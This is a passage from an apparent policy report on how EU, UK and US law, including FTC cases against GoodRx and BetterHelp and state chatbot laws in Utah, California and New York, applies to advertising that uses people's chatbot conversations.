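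It would be difficult for one person to prove that he would not have spent the money without the suggestions, since people do buy watches after break-ups. But the company could measure the effect across a group. Suppose it randomly switched off sponsored suggestions for half of its recently separated users, and found that they spent an average of €250 a month while the others spent €310. The suggestions would have caused an average of €60 of extra spending per person a month, which few courts would call significant harm. But if the whole difference came from one user in 20, each of those users would have spent an extra €1,200 a month. A regulator would therefore need to see how the spending was distributed, and only the company has those records.

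Under the guidelines, harm can be financial or psychological, and its seriousness depends partly on how long it lasts, whether it can be undone and how vulnerable the person was. A loss of €6,000 might be serious for a nurse and trivial for a surgeon. Harm can also build up from many small purchases, but most advertising still does too little harm to each person to qualify.

Older consumer law may fit this case better than the AI Act. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans aggressive selling, and one factor in judging it is whether the trader knowingly exploited a "specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. The regulator would not have to show significant harm, but it would have to show undue influence, meaning that the company used a position of power to apply pressure. A trusted adviser that remembers everything the consumer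 has confided might well hold such a position, though no court seems to have decided how this applies to a chatbot.

British law is a little more favourable to him. Britain has no equivalent of Article 5, but under its Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, consumers can count as vulnerable because of their circumstances, as well as their age, health or credulity. Its competition regulator can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for unfair practices without first going to court.

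### Too narrow or too vague

Almost every row of the table above supports critics who find the European rules too narrow. The DSA protects only listed kinds of sensitive information, but a chatbot can use any fact about a person. People's weaknesses also change from week to week, while Article 5(1)(b) covers a fixed list of groups. The most serious limit is the requirement of significant harm. Advertising often does a little harm to very many people, and Article 5 is poorly suited to such cases even if the total harm is large.

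Companies have the opposite complaint, that they can't tell in advance what "purposefully manipulative" or "appreciably impairing" means. Mooij and Puri, who want stronger protection, share some of this concern. They point out that some people use a chatbot only as a search engine, in reply to the argument that advertising in chatbots is manipulative by design because people treat the chatbot as a confidant. Consumer law normally judges an ad by its effect on a reasonably informed and cautious average consumer. They ask whether such a person should suspect a sales motive even when looking up a recipe for apple pie.

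The Court of Justice made this standard somewhat more realistic in 2024, when it ruled in a case about an Italian lender that cognitive biases can impair an average consumer's decisions. A regulator must still show that the practice in question was likely to distort those decisions.

Mooij and Puri suggest judging the prompt instead of the person. This approach would protect a question about getting over a break-up from commercial exploitation, but not one about apple pie. It would help the man in the example and give companies a clearer rule. However, companies would have to classify people's emotional states to protect them, and their classifiers could be biased. The approach could also miss vulnerable people whose prompts seem ordinary, such as someone who asks about apple pie because they are baking alone for the first time in years.

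They also suggest limiting the amount of personal history that may influence an ad, for example to ten data points. This limit would be simple to state but hard to enforce without inspecting the software. They concede that even a few facts can undermine someone's autonomy, and for the man whose partner left, a single fact would be enough.

Article 5's narrowness is a bigger problem than its vagueness. A company can easily comply with Article 5 by disclosing sponsors and keeping ads away from people in distress, and OpenAI already promises to do roughly that for mental health. Careful drafting by a regulator cannot make the article cover a harm below its threshold.

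The Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act that could cover some of these cases. The plan followed a 2024 review of consumer law, which estimated that unfair online practices cost consumers at least €7.9 billion a year. The subjects under consideration include deceptive and addictive design, and personalisation that exploits people's vulnerabilities. The Commission consulted the public between July and October 2025 and scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on a text, and companies would normally get time to adapt, so the act is unlikely to protect anyone before 2028.

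Advertising trade groups such as IAB Europe argue that existing laws are enough and that regulators should enforce those first. The ICO's finding and the Cologne ruling partly support this argument on privacy, since neither needed a new law. The argument is much weaker on manipulation, where someone has to prove how a hidden influence affected a person's decision. BEUC, the consumer organisation that objected to Meta's choice screens, wants companies to bear more of the burden of proof. In the example, the company would then have to produce its records of spending by separated users, or explain why it had never checked.

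## American enforcement and state laws, from health apps to chatbots

The United States has no general ban on behavioural advertising and no federal equivalent of the GDPR. The main federal safeguard is the Federal Trade Commission's power to act against companies that mislead people or treat them unfairly. The FTC used it in 2023 against two health services that had sent customers' data to advertising platforms. The approach in those cases covers some uses of chatbot conversations, but only a few states have begun to address the others.

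### How a promise becomes a rule

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and the FTC (2023) calls it the agency's primary enforcement tool. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that people can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits.

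Deception is usually easier to prove, because the FTC doesn't have to show how much privacy people ought to have. It compares what the company did with what the company's own privacy policy said. A company that promises a lot of privacy can therefore be in more legal danger than one that promises very little.

Companies can also weaken their privacy policies. Since a 2004 case against Gateway Learning, a seller of reading courses, the FTC has objected when a company applies a weaker policy to data it collected under a stronger one. A company can often apply the weaker policy to new data if it announces the change clearly.

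The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. It usually negotiates a consent order instead, and in 2023 each violation of such an order could cost up to $50,120. Facebook's $5 billion fine in 2019 was so large partly because the company was already under an order.

### GoodRx and BetterHelp

GoodRx offers discounts on prescription drugs. The company once promised in its privacy policy never to give advertisers "any information that reveals a personal health condition", according to The Markup's *The FTC Is Taking on Telehealth's Data Sharing Problem, Starting with GoodRx* (2023). The FTC alleged that GoodRx nevertheless shared users' medications and conditions with Facebook, Google, the advertising company Criteo and others.

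In August 2019 GoodRx made lists of people who had bought particular drugs, such as those for heart disease and blood pressure. It uploaded their email addresses, phone numbers and advertising identifiers to Facebook, which matched these to their accounts. GoodRx then used ordinary customer-list targeting to show them health-related ads.

The Markup reported that GoodRx's policy had contained the promise about advertisers only until March 2019. But the FTC also alleged that GoodRx falsely claimed to follow an industry code that requires consent before using health information for ads, and that it displayed a seal wrongly suggesting that it complied with HIPAA, the federal health privacy law.

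GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million, less than three cents for each of the 55 million people who had visited or used its service since 2017. The order permanently bans GoodRx from disclosing health data to outside companies for advertising. GoodRx must also get explicit consent before disclosing health data for other purposes, and must tell the companies that received the data to delete it.

BetterHelp matches people with therapists online. In a questionnaire, it asked new customers about depression, suicidal thoughts and medication, and told them their information would "stay private between you and your counselor", according to the FTC's *BetterHelp, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2023). TechRadar's *BetterHelp banned from sharing customer data with advertisers, social media giants* reported that the company uploaded more than 7 million email addresses to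 Facebook in 2017 and 2018, and that Facebook matched about 4 million of them to accounts.

BetterHelp also told Facebook which customers had been in therapy before, so that Facebook could find similar people and show them ads. The FTC said this brought in tens of thousands of paying customers. Snapchat, Pinterest and Criteo received data as well.

BetterHelp replied that the FTC's allegations concerned "limited, encrypted information" and that the practice was standard in the industry. It also said it had never shared members' names or clinical data from therapy sessions. But the fact that someone is a customer of a counselling service is itself sensitive, and the encryption didn't stop Facebook from recognising 4 million people. If the practice was as common as BetterHelp said, that supports a wider rule.

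The FTC's order, finalised in July 2023, bans BetterHelp from sharing health data for advertising and from sharing any personal information with outside companies for retargeting. It also requires outside privacy assessments every two years for 20 years. BetterHelp paid $7.8 million towards refunds. That may not have been much of a deterrent, since 30,000 new customers paying $60 a week would bring in that much in just over four weeks. The threat of penalties for breaking the order is probably a stronger deterrent.

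### Health details in a general chatbot

HIPAA covers health care providers, insurers and companies that handle data for them. Many telehealth firms stay outside it by refusing insurance and acting as middlemen, according to The Markup. General chatbots are usually outside it too, so HIPAA protects what the woman with sore knees tells her doctor about her arthritis medicine, but usually not the same sentence typed into ChatGPT.

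The FTC's reasoning applies most clearly to the trackers on chatbot websites. The case of the health chatbot that leaked a prompt about anxiety would closely resemble BetterHelp's if the chatbot's maker had promised to keep conversations private. The leak might be accidental, but the FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive.

Enforcement is harder when a chatbot company chooses the ads itself. The FTC could enforce Meta's and OpenAI's promises about health topics, but only what the companies actually promised. Meta's promise doesn't clearly cover other interests that happen to reveal an illness, and OpenAI has already narrowed its promise.

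The remedies also fit these companies poorly. The central ban in both health orders is on giving data to outsiders, but Meta and OpenAI match ads to conversations on their own systems. A ban copied from the GoodRx order would therefore change little about how they choose ads.

A company that made no promises could still face an unfairness claim. One count against BetterHelp alleged that collecting, using and disclosing health information without explicit consent was unfair, whatever the company had said. The groups that complained about Meta's AI chats made a similar argument. An unfairness theory would protect chatbot users much better than the deception theory, but BetterHelp settled, so no court tested it, and the settlement doesn't bind other companies.

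The FTC also has the more specific Health Breach Notification Rule, which requires certain companies that hold personal health records to tell people about unauthorised disclosures. The rule allows fines for a first violation, which is why GoodRx paid a penalty. The FTC did not use it against BetterHelp. Commissioner Christine Wilson explained in a statement published with the FTC analysis that the rule covered records that could draw on several sources, while BetterHelp held only what customers had told it. The FTC broadened the rule's wording in 2024. A chatbot that imports hospital records and fitness tracker data would fit the rule better than one that holds only what a user has typed.

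In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents about their privacy policies and about safety incidents. A subpoena is a demand for evidence and doesn't mean the FTC has found that either company broke a promise.

### Utah's limit on using the conversation

Utah's HB 452, in force since 7 May 2025, covers generative AI chatbots whose conversations resemble those with a therapist, if the supplier presents the chatbot as able to help with mental health conditions or a reasonable person would believe it can. Regardless of what a supplier has promised, Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) bans it from selling or sharing what users type, with narrow exceptions, such as sharing with contractors who keep the chatbot running.

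The chatbot may show ads during a conversation, but it must clearly label them and disclose any sponsorship or agreement to promote the product. The supplier may not use what a user types to decide whether to show an ad, which product to advertise or how to present it.

If a man tells such a chatbot that he hasn't slept since his wife left, it can't respond with a mattress ad, even a labelled one, because it would be using his message to choose the product. It could show the same labelled ad to every user, as long as it didn't rewrite the ad to reflect what he said.

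Utah's law covers everything a user types, so it bans contextual advertising based on the conversation, which most privacy rules don't restrict. Nobody has to decide which facts are sensitive, and this avoids a weakness in European law, under which information about a recent separation isn't special category data.

There are two exceptions. A supplier can use a message to decide whether to advertise the chatbot itself, for example by offering a paid plan, but it can't tailor the offer to what the person said. The chatbot can recommend a particular licensed professional. It is unclear whether the disclosure rule would apply if that professional had paid for the recommendation.

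The law's main limitation is its scope, because many people discuss their mental health with general chatbots, whose makers can argue that they don't offer anything like therapy. The law might still cover some of these chatbots, since its test is what a reasonable person would believe. Fines of up to $2,500 per violation could add up quickly if each targeted ad counts as a separate violation.

Washington State's broader health privacy law, the My Health My Data Act of 2023, generally requires consent to collect health data for anything beyond the service a person asked for. It also covers health facts that a company infers from other information, so it could apply to a general-purpose chatbot that used someone's hiking preferences to identify an illness.

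### California and the bills of 2026

California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, and must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user every three hours to take a break.

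California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) contains no rule on advertising, so a companion app could use a lonely person's messages to choose ads without violating it. The bill does let anyone injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000, while Utah's law leaves enforcement to the state.

California's second law, SB 1119, or Adam's Law, covers advertising to children. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027 (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). A California Legislature analysis from before the final vote described a ban on using data about a child to target ads at that child, including through product placement in chats. The sponsor's California Senate release described the version that passed as placing "strict limitations" on such ads.

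| Law | Chatbots covered | Using chats to choose ads | Private lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah HB 452 | Mental health | Banned, with an exception for promoting the chatbot itself | No provision |
| California SB 243 | Companion | No rule | Yes |
| California SB 1119 | Companion, for users under 18 | Restricted | For some violations |

Adam's Law requires operators to determine every user's age or protect everyone as if they were children, so a company can't avoid the rules by not asking. Operators must also turn off lasting conversational memory for children by default, which would leave less history to use for advertising. Eichen and Leong expect the law to cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as apps sold as companions.

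The *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists 98 chatbot bills in 34 states, along with three federal proposals. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026), some bills would only require companies to collect less data or encrypt it, while others would ban selling chat logs or using them for ads. Utah's HB 438, which included rules on ads inside chats, has failed to advance.

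*People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model for legislators by the campaign group EPIC, would restrict how companies use personal data from outside the chat, such as a data broker's profile, to shape a chatbot's answers. But personal data made chatbots only slightly more persuasive in experiments, so the rule would protect privacy more than it would reduce persuasion.

Representative Seth Magaziner introduced a federal bill, the AI Advertising Disclosure Act, on 25 August 2026. It would require chatbots and AI search engines to disclose when a paid arrangement has influenced an answer (Office of Rep. Seth Magaziner, *Magaziner Introduces Bill to Require AI Chatbots and Search Results to Disclose*, 2026). The FTC can probably treat a hidden sponsor as deceptive already, but under the bill it would not have to prove deception in each case. Salvi and colleagues' bookshop experiment suggests,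 however, that labels alone may not change much.

### Children under 13, and everyone older

The main federal protection for children is the rule under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). Services aimed at children, and services whose operators know a user is under 13, must get a parent's consent before collecting the child's personal information. The FTC amended the rule in 2025, and companies had until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. They now need a parent's separate consent before giving a child's data to another company for targeted advertising.

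The amendment has the same limitation as the GoodRx order. A company that chooses ads on its own systems doesn't give the data to anyone else, so it needs the parent's general consent but not the new separate consent. The rule also covers only children under 13, which leaves out teenagers who use chatbots.

*The Persuasion Pipeline* (Kopp, 2026), a report for the Center for Digital Democracy, says that 64% of American teenagers have used AI chatbots and 30% use them daily. Kopp surveyed nine companies and concluded that seven (Meta, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Snap and xAI) were confirmed or likely to be putting ads in AI chats or using chats to target ads elsewhere. The finding shows how common the business model has become, but it combines confirmed cases with likely ones and doesn't measure how many children saw such ads. The center is a campaign group that had joined the complaint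 about Meta.

Kopp's more important argument is that privacy rules about storing and sharing records do little to limit the use of inferences that last only a few seconds. A chatbot can infer that a teenager feels left out, act on that inference in its next sentence and then discard it. Kopp also points out that an ad system can direct products at teenagers without knowing anyone's age, by learning who responds.

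States have started to regulate how chatbots behave towards children as well as what data they keep. A New York law signed on 28 October 2026 bans 12 categories of unsafe features for users under 18, such as pretending to be human (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). From January 2027, the state's attorney general can seek damages, the destruction of data or the shutdown of a chatbot. Earlier in October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their own consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT hurt children and deceived adults (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

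### The federal ban that never passed

In January 2022 three Democrats in Congress, Anna Eshoo, Jan Schakowsky and Cory Booker, introduced the Banning Surveillance Advertising Act. It would have stopped advertising companies from using personal data to target ads, except for a broad location such as a city. It would also have barred advertisers from targeting people by race, religion or other protected traits, or with data bought from brokers. Congress never passed the bill.

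Supporters of a ban argued that regulating one abuse at a time would never be enough, because the business model rewards companies for collecting as much data as they can. The health cases support this argument. GoodRx used a standard Facebook tool in a standard way, and the FTC acted years later, after journalists and campaigners had drawn attention to such practices. A ban would have made the upload unlawful whatever GoodRx had promised, and would have spared people many consent banners.

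Opponents, including the advertising industry, argued that the ban would hurt small businesses and the free services that ads pay for. The Meta experiment by Wernerfelt and colleagues gives this objection some weight, since gaining a customer cost more without data from other websites and apps. The experiment removed only that outside data, while the bill would also have restricted what a platform learns from its own users. But higher costs for advertisers don't show that free services would close, and contextual ads would still have brought in money.

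The bill explicitly allowed contextual advertising. That made sense for a news site, where the context is an article that thousands of people read, but in a chatbot it is what one person has just confided. Under the bill, OpenAI could probably have kept matching ads to the current conversation if it stopped using customer lists and past chats to target them. Utah's law, though much narrower, would have given the man who couldn't sleep more protection.
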